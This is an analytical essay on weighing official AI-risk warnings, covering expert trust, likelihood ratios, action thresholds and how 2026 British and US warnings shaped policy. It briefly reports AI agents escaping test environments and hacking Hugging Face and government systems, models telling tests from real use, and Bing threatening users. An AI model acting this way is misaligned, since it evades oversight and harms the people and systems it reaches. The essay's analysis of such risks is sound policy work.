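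David Coady argued in *When experts disagree* (2006) that the central principle of Goldman's argument is not true in general and that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower can be informative by choosing carefully whom to follow. If a cautious agency repeats only the warnings of allies that have proved reliable, its decision to repeat a warning is some evidence that the ally is reliable, even if the agency did not check the danger itself. Goldman's formula can account for this, since such an agency is more likely to repeat true warnings than false ones, but a reader who ignores every repeated warning would miss it. This evidence adds most when the original source is obscure and little when it is the NSA, because most readers already had a view of the NSA's reliability.

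### Choosing whom to trust

John Hardwig wrote in 1985 that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. But Tyler Burge and Richard Foley held that people have some reason to accept what they are told unless they have stronger reasons not to. That principle does not help people choose between two speakers who contradict each other, as people did in the week of the encryption warning.

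Goldman argued that trust in experts need not be blind, because a reader who doesn't understand an expert's reasons can still have grounds for thinking they are good. He listed five sources of evidence: the arguments each side gives, agreement among other experts, formal credentials and other appraisals of the experts, the experts' interests, and their track records.

Most of the arguments will be too technical for a legislator to check directly, but anyone can notice when one side keeps answering the other's objections and gets no answers to its own. Goldman counts this as modest evidence of expertise, but warns that a practised debater can look better informed than they are. At a hearing on the Zero Energy test, a legislator could ask AISI's staff what difference a team of human defenders would have made, and ask a sceptic why an older model failed on a network that two newer ones could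 take over. A witness who changes the subject gives the committee some reason to doubt their expertise.

Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove bias, because the companies may have paid mainly for studies of promising drugs. But it suggests that another company-sponsored study without an unfavourable conclusion adds little information, while one that criticises the drug is worth reading closely. An AI company's account of its own model's misconduct is worth reading closely for the same reason.

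Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all, because a claim that only experts can judge today may be one anybody can judge later. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Most people can't assess it now, but anyone in Santa Fe that day can check it by looking up. The NCSC's forecasts for 2027 will become checkable in the same way. So will forecasts of superhuman AI, but perhaps too late to help people decide whom to believe about it.

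### When a warning adds nothing

Once a reader has the evidence behind a warning, the warning has a likelihood ratio of about 1, because the official would have drawn the same conclusion from that evidence whether or not the danger was real. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement of 7 September, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), gave Parliament AISI's estimate of how quickly models were improving at long cyber tasks. AISI had published the estimate in May. Narayan also listed the summer's incidents, which OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported themselves.

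A minister repeating those reports gave people who had already read them no reason to become more worried. Anyone who first heard the findings from the minister should have become more worried then, but not again on reading the originals. It is easy to double count this way by accident, because a finding seems new each time someone else announces it.

An official warning still deserves weight when readers cannot see the evidence behind it. *AISN #87* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the US government's encryption warning of 2 December, which rested on discoveries by AI companies. Outsiders had no mathematics to examine, so the warning was the best evidence most of them had. If the government publishes the work, cryptographers will be able to judge it directly and ignore the warning.

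Burnham's warning drew on both public and private information. The AISI letter he quoted is now public, but the Prime Minister's Office added that two days earlier he had asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their own research and how concerned they were. Their answers are not public, so his alarm is some evidence of what they told him. That evidence is second-hand, and both men run companies with a stake in what governments do next, so a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1 seems fair.

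Expert judgement can also deserve weight apart from the data. AISI's directors have watched many models being tested and may have noticed patterns they could not fit into four pages, much as an experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before the charts show it. But the nurse finds out within hours whether the hunch was right. Nobody has had such feedback on forecasts of losing control of AI, so the directors' judgement deserves more weight on how models behave in tests than on where the technology will lead.

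### When a belief is strong enough to act on

A measure is worth buying when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. Let *p* be the probability of the danger, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the fraction of that loss the measure would prevent, and *C* the measure's cost. The measure pays when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*)

Suppose a company could lose £20 million from a danger that may not be real. A £1 million measure that halves the loss would save £10 million if it is, so the measure pays once the probability of the danger being real exceeds 10%. An £8 million measure with the same effect needs a probability above 80%.

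After one warning, the reader who began at 10% is at 25%, which is high enough to justify the £1 million measure but far too low for the £8 million one. A second independent warning raises the belief to 50% and a third to 75%, so it would take four to justify the more expensive measure. One credible warning can therefore justify cheap defences without justifying costly restrictions, and it is consistent to accept the first and oppose the second.

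A warning changes the decision only if it moves the board's estimate of the danger past the threshold. A board that already put the danger at 15% should have bought the £1 million measure without a warning. Much of the NCSC's advice on AI-enabled attacks likewise recommends measures, such as updates and monitoring, that were already worth paying for.

The fraction *r* often gets the least scrutiny, and vendors seldom mention in their brochures how much it affects the threshold. If the £1 million measure would prevent only a tenth of the loss, its threshold rises from 10% to 50%.

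The result also depends on whose losses count. Suppose an attack would cost the company £20 million and its customers another £80 million, and the measure would halve both losses. Including the customers' losses lowers the threshold to 2%. This is a reason for governments to require defences that companies wouldn't choose on their own. Governments can use the same calculation for their own spending. The Budget put £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. If this prevented a tenth of a £20 billion national loss, it would be worth the money if the probability of that loss were above 25%.

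The formula can seem to justify any measure against the catastrophes that some people fear from AI. If the loss is a million times larger, the threshold is a million times lower, so even a far-fetched danger meets it. One protection is to scrutinize *r* as strictly as *p*. A halt in one country might prevent very little if the work only moves to another. Drastic measures can also create large dangers, for example by concentrating control of AI in a few hands, and the calculation should include these. Large losses still matter. A 5% chance of a catastrophe is not far-fetched, and most people would give up a good deal to halve it.

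### False alarms, delay and reversibility

The threshold can also be written in terms of mistakes. Let *F* be the cost of acting on a false alarm, and let *M* be the net cost of a miss, meaning the loss that acting would have prevented minus the price of acting. It is worth acting when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

For the £1 million measure, *F* is £1 million and *M* is £10 million minus £1 million, or £9 million, which gives 10% again. For the £8 million measure, *F* is £8 million and *M* is £2 million, which gives 80%.

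When the threshold for acting is low, most justified precautions will look unnecessary afterwards. If a board buys the cheap measure every time it faces a danger with a 15% probability, about 85% of those dangers won't occur. Shareholders who count only the false alarms will think the board panics easily, even though it made the right decision each time.

Many decisions are about whether to act now or find out more first. Suppose the company puts the danger at 50%. Buying the £8 million measure would then lose £3 million on average, because the expected saving is only £5 million. But if an investigation could establish for certain whether the danger was real, the company would buy the measure only when it was needed, and would then gain £2 million. That would happen half the time, so the investigation is worth up to £1 million, even though the measure isn't worth buying without it.

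Delay has a price when the danger may arrive in the meantime. At 25%, the £1 million measure has an expected gain of £1.5 million if the company buys it today. Suppose that the company could instead wait for a free and perfectly reliable investigation, and that a fraction *d* of the danger falls within the waiting period. Waiting is better only if

0.25 × (10 × (1 − *d*) − 1) > 1.5

which requires *d* to be below 0.3. Real investigations cost money and often prove inconclusive, so in practice the company should tolerate even less risk while it waits. Cheap defences against attacks that are already happening are therefore poor candidates for further study.

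Reversibility also matters, because a measure that people can cancel does less harm if the warning turns out to be false. For example, a company can end a monitoring contract after a year far more easily than it can rehire a research team it has broken up. Failing to act can also be irreversible. Once a developer has published an open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies, so postponing a release for three months leaves more options than allowing it.

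Governments can also prepare now to act later. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In response, the institute proposed creating "option value". It recommended, among other things, that the United States and China draw up joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. A government that later decides to slow research down will need a method of verification, and preparing one is far cheaper than the slowdown itself.

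In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues present all of their recommendations as ones that few people should regret. That is plausible for verification, but they also recommend making sure that companies can build data centres in America, which someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast might regret a great deal.

### How much evidence policy should wait for

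Governments face the same choice with worse information and greater consequences. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

This description of the problem is fair and names both possible mistakes, but a legislator can quote it to support almost any timetable. Bengio and colleagues made no specific policy recommendations, in keeping with the report's purpose. They did give one reason to doubt that waiting will help. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. If that continues, there may be more evidence next year, but it may be less reliable.

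In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors took the stricter position that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Casper and colleagues quote the passage as part of a wider movement for evidence-based AI policy. The movement also included California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024.

The best argument for a high standard of evidence is that bad rules are hard to remove. A law that restricts the wrong thing can burden researchers for years, protect companies that can afford the lawyers, and leave the real danger untouched. Writing in *Science* in July 2025, Bommasani and colleagues wanted research to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people could already do with existing tools such as search engines. A model that explains how to make a poison adds little if the instructions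 are already easy to find. Without that comparison, a government might restrict AI and barely reduce poisonings.

They did not want governments to wait. They acknowledged that tobacco companies had exploited inconclusive studies to delay regulation, and recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about safety, monitor harms afterwards and give legal protection to outside researchers. They also favoured agreeing in advance on what governments will do if certain evidence appears, which is possible even among people who disagree about whether a danger will arrive.

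Casper and colleagues had criticised the 2024 version in February 2025, arguing that the available evidence is biased, so a policy that follows it closely will systematically neglect some dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the flight that destroyed it, and that record contributed to engineers neglecting warnings.

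Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it makes process rules more necessary, because those rules produce information. They list 15 process rules, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, Britain had fully or partly adopted only one of them as of February 2025, by setting up AISI.

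Opponents reply that such rules are burdensome and lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily, and that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded people to pass them. The second answer is convincing, but the first is less so for small developers, who have made no such promises and have fewer staff to do the work. A company can also file a 200-page risk assessment that leaves out the most important measurements, and an understaffed regulator may not notice. Process rules therefore need officials who can understand the documents companies file.

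Casper and colleagues also pointed out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that AI rules might affect. Bommasani and colleagues did list such ties in *Science*. The omission was a good reason to read the 2024 article more carefully, but it doesn't refute an argument that readers can assess directly.

By then the two groups were closer than the titles of their articles suggest. Both wanted outside testing, more disclosure and incident monitoring before the science was settled, and Bommasani and Casper both later belonged to the writing group of the International AI Safety Report. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about which measures are "highly committal". This matters because, under the threshold formula, different measures need different amounts of evidence. Rules that mainly produce information usually impose little burden and have a low threshold,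 so one good warning may be enough to justify them. Bans and licences have a high threshold, and a government should normally want evidence that others can inspect before imposing them. The exception is a danger so severe and irreversible that the evidence would come too late. People who fear losing control of AI believe they are facing such a danger. They can't be expected to accept a standard of proof that only a catastrophe would meet, but they should explain why the restriction they prefer would work.

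### A worksheet

The worksheet below applies these steps to the NCSC's warning about British company networks and to AISI's warning about control. The decision-makers are a board whose company could lose £20 million, and a member of Parliament. The beliefs, ratios and costs are illustrative, and readers should replace them with their own.

| Question | Cyber warning | Control warning |
|---|---|---|
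| What did the official claim? | The newest models may be able to break into "a proportion" of British company networks | AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it |
| What is a version with a date? | An AI-assisted attack costs the company £20 million by December 2027 | By December 2028 a developer loses control of a model, which does serious harm outside the company |
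| How likely did the official say it was? | "Possible – perhaps likely" | No probability; "highly uncertain" |
| What public evidence is there? | AISI's test; reports of more attacks | Faster AI research; models breaking out of cyber tests |
| What does the warning add? | Unpublished casework and judgement | Access to companies and judgement |
| Who else has said it? | News reports of the same post | Burnham and, in part, Metreweli |
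| Starting belief | 10% | 5% |
| Ratio for the public evidence | 3 | 3 |
| Ratio for what the warning adds | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ratio for the repeats | 1 | 1 |
| Updated belief | 33% | 19% |
| Cheap measure and its threshold | Faster updates and night-time monitoring for £1 million: 10% | Outside checks and incident reports, at 2% of the harm they would prevent: 2% |
| Costly measure and its threshold | Rebuilding the network for £8 million: 80% | A halt to training larger models, at half the harm it would prevent: 50% |
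| Decision | Buy the cheap measure now | Vote for the checks; prepare for a halt but don't impose one |
| What would change it? | A failed security audit, or an open model that can solve Zero Energy | A rise or fall in serious failures per thousand test runs |

The cheap measures remain worthwhile even if the starting belief changes a lot. With the same ratios, the board should pay for updates and monitoring if it started above about 2.4%. A member of Parliament who started at 0.5% would end just above the threshold for outside checks, though this result depends on the checks being as cheap as the worksheet assumes.

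Decisions about the costly measures depend much more on starting beliefs. Rebuilding the network makes sense only for a board whose starting belief was above about 47%. A halt makes sense for any member of Parliament who started above about 18%, and many informed people fall on each side of that figure. Two members who accept every measurement in AISI's research could therefore vote in opposite ways. They would learn more from comparing their starting beliefs and their estimates of what a halt would cost than from rereading the letter.

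## How official warnings change policy

On the afternoon of Burnham's warning to MPs, Downing Street listed a new cabinet committee, a proposed international agreement, several reviews, a bill and £500 million of spending. The government had announced most of these measures weeks or months earlier, and a cyber attack better explains several of the others, so someone reading the list could easily give the warning too much credit.

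### How a warning can affect policy

A warning can make busy people pay attention to a subject they have put off. It can help a minister defend new spending or a new agency, and it can make MPs reluctant to vote against a bill. Officials also use warnings to get companies and the public to act. On 2 December the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" against attacks, as Barker (2026) reported in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. Other warnings are mainly for foreign governments, and some are for several audiences at once. In her Doha speech, Metreweli asked states, businesses and individuals to follow their national cyber security guidance, according to Al-Monitor's *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026).

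The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how subjects reach a government's agenda. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. Kingdon described three streams that run fairly independently. In the problem stream, people start to see a condition as a problem, perhaps because of an indicator such as a rising accident rate, or a "focusing event" such as a crash. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of minister and shifts in public mood. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens for a while, and people try to present their favourite proposals as the answer to the problem.

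On this account, a warning seldom creates a policy by itself. It draws attention to a problem, and the government's response then depends largely on which proposals are ready. Kingdon also found that presidents and other prominent politicians strongly influenced which subjects got attention, while civil servants, academics and other specialists supplied most of the options. A prime minister's warning should therefore do more to raise AI on the agenda than to change which measures are considered.

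Britain in November 2026 fits the three-streams theory fairly well. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was a focusing event, AISI's test results were an indicator, and a prime minister four months into the job was about to take over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. But analysts can fit almost any decision to the theory afterwards. They can use it to decide where to look for a warning's influence, but they need dates and documents to find out whether the warning had any.

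### What Britain had already begun

| Measure | Earliest public sign | Most likely driver |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Introduced in 2025, after years of work | Long-standing concern about cyber attacks |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Expected in mid-November 2026, after earlier delays | The same |
| International agreement on AI | Promised at Labour's autumn conference | Summer incidents and political pressure |
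| Changes to the Bill on AI incidents | 12 October | Summer incidents |
| MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre | 13 October | Probably MI5's own cases |
| AI security money in the Budget | 24 October | Existing programmes and summer incidents |
| Investigation and reviews of cyber defences | 30 November | The DWP attack |
| Review of whether the Bill should cover government services | 30 November | The DWP attack and older criticism |
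| AI Cabinet Committee | 30 November | Possibly AISI's letter and talks with companies |

The Bill is the clearest case of a measure that was already under way. It had been in development for more than five years (Martin, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, 2026). The Commons considered amendments from the House of Lords on 24 November (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026), six days before Burnham spoke.

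Warnings could still have changed what the Bill contains. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that the government would consider using the Bill to protect essential services better against emerging threats (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A week later, ministers tabled an amendment to help them learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The amendment probably includes the clause that Smith (2026) criticised in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Smith wrote that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

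On 30 November the government promised a further amendment that would commit it to reviewing whether the Bill's rules should cover government services. Critics had pointed out since January that most of the public sector fell outside the Bill. A House of Lords committee repeated the complaint on 16 November, eight days before the Commons vote, and Martin reports that it called the government "complacent". Ministers promised the review only after attackers had hit a government department, which opened what Kingdon calls a policy window for a proposal that was already prepared. The attack probably did more to secure the review than either the peers' report or AISI's letter, which was mostly about a different danger.

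The Budget money also came before the letter. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out the main items on 24 October:

- £165 million for protection against biological threats, including a new laboratory
- £120 million for AISI
- £70 million for a centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure
- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents in defence

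These add up to £415 million, or £250 million without the biological items. Downing Street's description of the £500 million does not mention biology, so the two totals may not cover the same things. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put the figure above £700 million by including support for British technology firms. Some of the spending was older still, such as the £115 million from the Defence Investment Plan that Narayan listed in September for AI biosecurity and a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

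On 13 October the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, warned that AI was "supercharging" Britain's cyber security problems and said his teams had caught terrorists trying to use it. In the same speech he launched the AI Threat Assessment Centre, which will combine expertise from several bodies to "separate the bluster from the realities" (Khanna, 2026, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*). MI5 must have planned the centre before the speech, so the public warning did not cause its creation.

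Burnham's international agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact, has a similar history. He had already promised at the Labour conference to put AI "centre stage" during Britain's G20 presidency and to develop a "new global code" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Other leaders were moving in the same direction, and by 28 September a group of heads of state had issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) responds to that call.

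Only the name and the four guardrails were new on 30 November. The first guardrail is that AI does what people want, and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The second is that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly. The third is that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and the fourth is that AI remains a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors. On 18 November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had included incident reporting and independent checks among ten gaps in British law. Burnham wants the compact agreed during a presidency that ends with a summit in Manchester in November 2027. Barker suspects that the timetable could shift dramatically, judging by Burnham's first four months in office.

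The AI Cabinet Committee is the only measure on the list with no obvious earlier trace. Burnham announced it a day after the date on AISI's letter and two days after speaking to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If any measure shows the influence of a warning, this one does, but the influence came from private briefings, not Burnham's public statement. The committee was also easy to create, since a prime minister can set one up without a vote or a new budget.

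None of the measures was a new law on frontier AI. Narayan had said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and in a letter to MPs on 23 September he promised only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). Burnham's much more alarming language two months later did not immediately change that position.

### Testing whether a warning mattered

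The easiest way to test whether a warning changed a policy is to check which came first, because a warning can't cause a decision made before it. This test can rule out influence but can't establish it. It also requires knowing when officials decided on the policy, which is often months before they announce it.

A second test is whether the documents behind a decision cite the warning. On 14 October, a day after McCallum's speech, the same Commons committee announced a long-term inquiry into AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) gave "extreme risk warnings" from senior security figures as one reason, alongside whistleblowers' testimony and resignations. McCallum may therefore have helped turn one hearing into a long inquiry, but he can't have prompted the hearing. The committee held it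 on the day he spoke, and Narayan's letter shows that it was planning one three weeks earlier.

The committee's November report cites McCallum once in its opening account of the dangers. Its summary relies more on recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and reached government systems. Incidents had also prompted earlier scrutiny. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of the science committee asked Narayan for his view of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Three days after the letter, Narayan gave Parliament a statement on the summer's incidents.

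The third test, usually the most informative, is to look at what happens without a warning. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted hospitals across England. The government commissioned a review of the lessons without being prompted by a warning about AI, and the health service's chief information officer published it in February 2018. This suggests that Burnham's government would have reviewed its defences after the DWP attack even without a warning.

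The usual pace of announcements matters too. Ministers and MI5 set out AI security measures on at least five dates between 7 September and 24 October, a period of 48 days. If announcements came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any given week would be

1 − e^(−7 × 5/48) ≈ 0.52

Even if AISI had never written its letter, there was roughly an even chance that the government would announce some new measure that week. This estimate is rough because the October announcements were bunched together. But when the government announces measures so often, a measure that appears soon after a warning is weak evidence that the warning caused it.

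### The American case

American officials restricted two AI models in June 2026, before joining any of the public warnings discussed here. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), an executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

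The dates make some explanations unlikely. The Five Eyes agencies published their joint warning on 22 June, ten days after the withdrawal. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed the first of its own incidents on 30 July. Before the withdrawal, Anthropic had disclosed in April that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, and on 9 June it made Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, generally available. That release probably triggered the withdrawal three days later. Of the publicly known events, the April disclosure is the most likely to have led to the executive order. Officials may also have had secret test results, but outsiders can't tell when they received them.

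By September, incidents had become more important. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate asking for binding safety standards and independent audits (ARI, 2026). They cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts but did not mention any official warning. This is only modest evidence about what moved senators, because campaigners choose the arguments they expect to work.

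The two countries may differ partly because their governments have different powers. The Commerce Department could make Anthropic withdraw a model without persuading the public. AISI depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that this does not guarantee access to new models before release. A government that can't compel a foreign company has more reason to warn the public about it, so the number of public warnings is a poor guide to how worried each government is.

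### A warning that changed little

Leon Panetta's "cyber Pearl Harbor" speech did little for the cybersecurity bill it was meant to revive. In August 2012 the bill had won 52 votes in the Senate, where it needed 60 to proceed. Five weeks after the speech it won 51.

The problem was already on the agenda and the proposal was written, but the politics had not changed. Business groups and most Republicans still opposed the bill. President Obama signed an executive order in February 2013 that led to voluntary security standards, but officials had been drafting it before Panetta spoke, so the speech deserves little credit for it. The vote is an unusually clean test of the warning's effect because senators considered much the same bill before and after it. The vote doesn't rule out other effects, since companies may have spent more on security because of the speech.

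### How the public and companies respond

Warnings about catastrophic AI seem to change what people worry about. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This counts against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present problems.

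Hoes and Gilardi varied the message but not the speaker, so their results don't show whether people would believe an intelligence chief more readily than a professor. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 about whom they trusted to develop AI. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, and about half had that much in the US military. But people who trust a group to build AI may not believe its warnings about AI, and opinions may have changed a great deal since 2018.

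In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles on subjects such as whether nuclear submarines were practical, and attributed them to either a trusted or a distrusted source. Opinions moved towards the article by a net 23% with the trusted source and 7% with the distrusted one. A month later the difference had largely disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument better than who had made it. If the same happens with AI warnings, an official's standing may matter most in the days just after a warning.

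Companies often fail to act because they never hear the advice. In the British government's 2024 survey of cyber security breaches, only 12% of businesses had heard of the Cyber Essentials scheme, and about 3% said they followed it. Large firms were much more likely to know of it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) reports that in September 2026 ministers were inviting companies to sign a Cyber Resilience Pledge and Cyber Essentials was still growing. But the scheme started so small that it could double in size and still not reach most businesses.

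CISA's more specific advice seems to work better. The agency keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The security company Bitsight studied more than a million organisations in 2024 and found that they took a median of 174 days to fix a flaw in the catalogue, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Some of that difference would exist without CISA, because companies also hear about exploited flaws from other sources. Orders help more than advice. Bitsight found that federal agencies, which have to obey CISA's deadlines, were 56% more likely to meet them than other organisations.

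### Warning fatigue

Officials who warn often risk being ignored later. The best evidence for this comes from tornadoes, where forecasters can check each warning within the hour. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared areas by their false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. After allowing for other differences between tornadoes, such as their strength, they found that a ratio one standard deviation higher went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries.

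Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe whether people ignored the warnings. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto later asked people directly, in four surveys of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. The actual false-alarm ratio in a county did not predict whether people said they took shelter, and residents had little idea what the ratio was. The surveys make it less certain that false alarms caused the extra deaths, but they don't refute the casualty figures, because people may report more caution than they show.

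Tornado warnings are most like AI warnings about a particular software flaw, because a company can see whether anyone attacked and the protective step is as clear as going down to a basement. They are much less like Burnham's warning, which had no date, so people can't learn from it as they might when a siren sounds and no tornado comes. People may still lose patience with vague warnings, but the tornado data can't show how quickly.

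Fatigue also raises the probability at which it is worth acting. In the earlier example, a company considering a £1 million measure should act above a 10% probability, because a false alarm costs £1 million and a miss costs £9 million. If each false alarm also did £1 million of damage by making staff slower to respond next time, the threshold would rise to 2/(2 + 9), or about 18%. Agencies can limit the damage by naming the organisations at risk and saying when a warning has expired.

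### Acting on authority

Some critics object that warnings let governments act on authority instead of evidence. Most MPs can't assess a frontier model, so they may feel they have to approve whatever comes with a warning when a prime minister or spy chief says the danger is urgent. Smith's concern about the new clause shows why this matters, because a power to inspect companies worldwide would remain in law even if the danger that justified it turned out to be small.

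Burnham's defenders can reply that he asked AISI to publish its letter so Parliament could see the grounds for the warning. AISI published its technical primer the same day, and that evening Downing Street released a two-page letter on AI from Burnham to the Liaison Committee. This openness was better than keeping the basis for the warning secret, because readers could see the hedges Burnham's written statement had left out.

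The letter came out too late for MPs to prepare questions from it, and some of the evidence behind it belongs to the companies. According to Self, the directors also wrote that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only after it had begun. They may be right, but a minister could use the same argument to defend almost any measure, because it makes a lack of clear evidence unsurprising.

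The objection is therefore weak against the cabinet committee, which takes nothing from anyone, and stronger against new powers. Before voting on those powers, MPs could ask AISI to show, in private where necessary, which test or company disclosure supports each claim in the letter. They already have a way to do this, since AISI appeared before the Commons committee in October. Americans had less information to work with, as the Trump administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its framework for testing models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).
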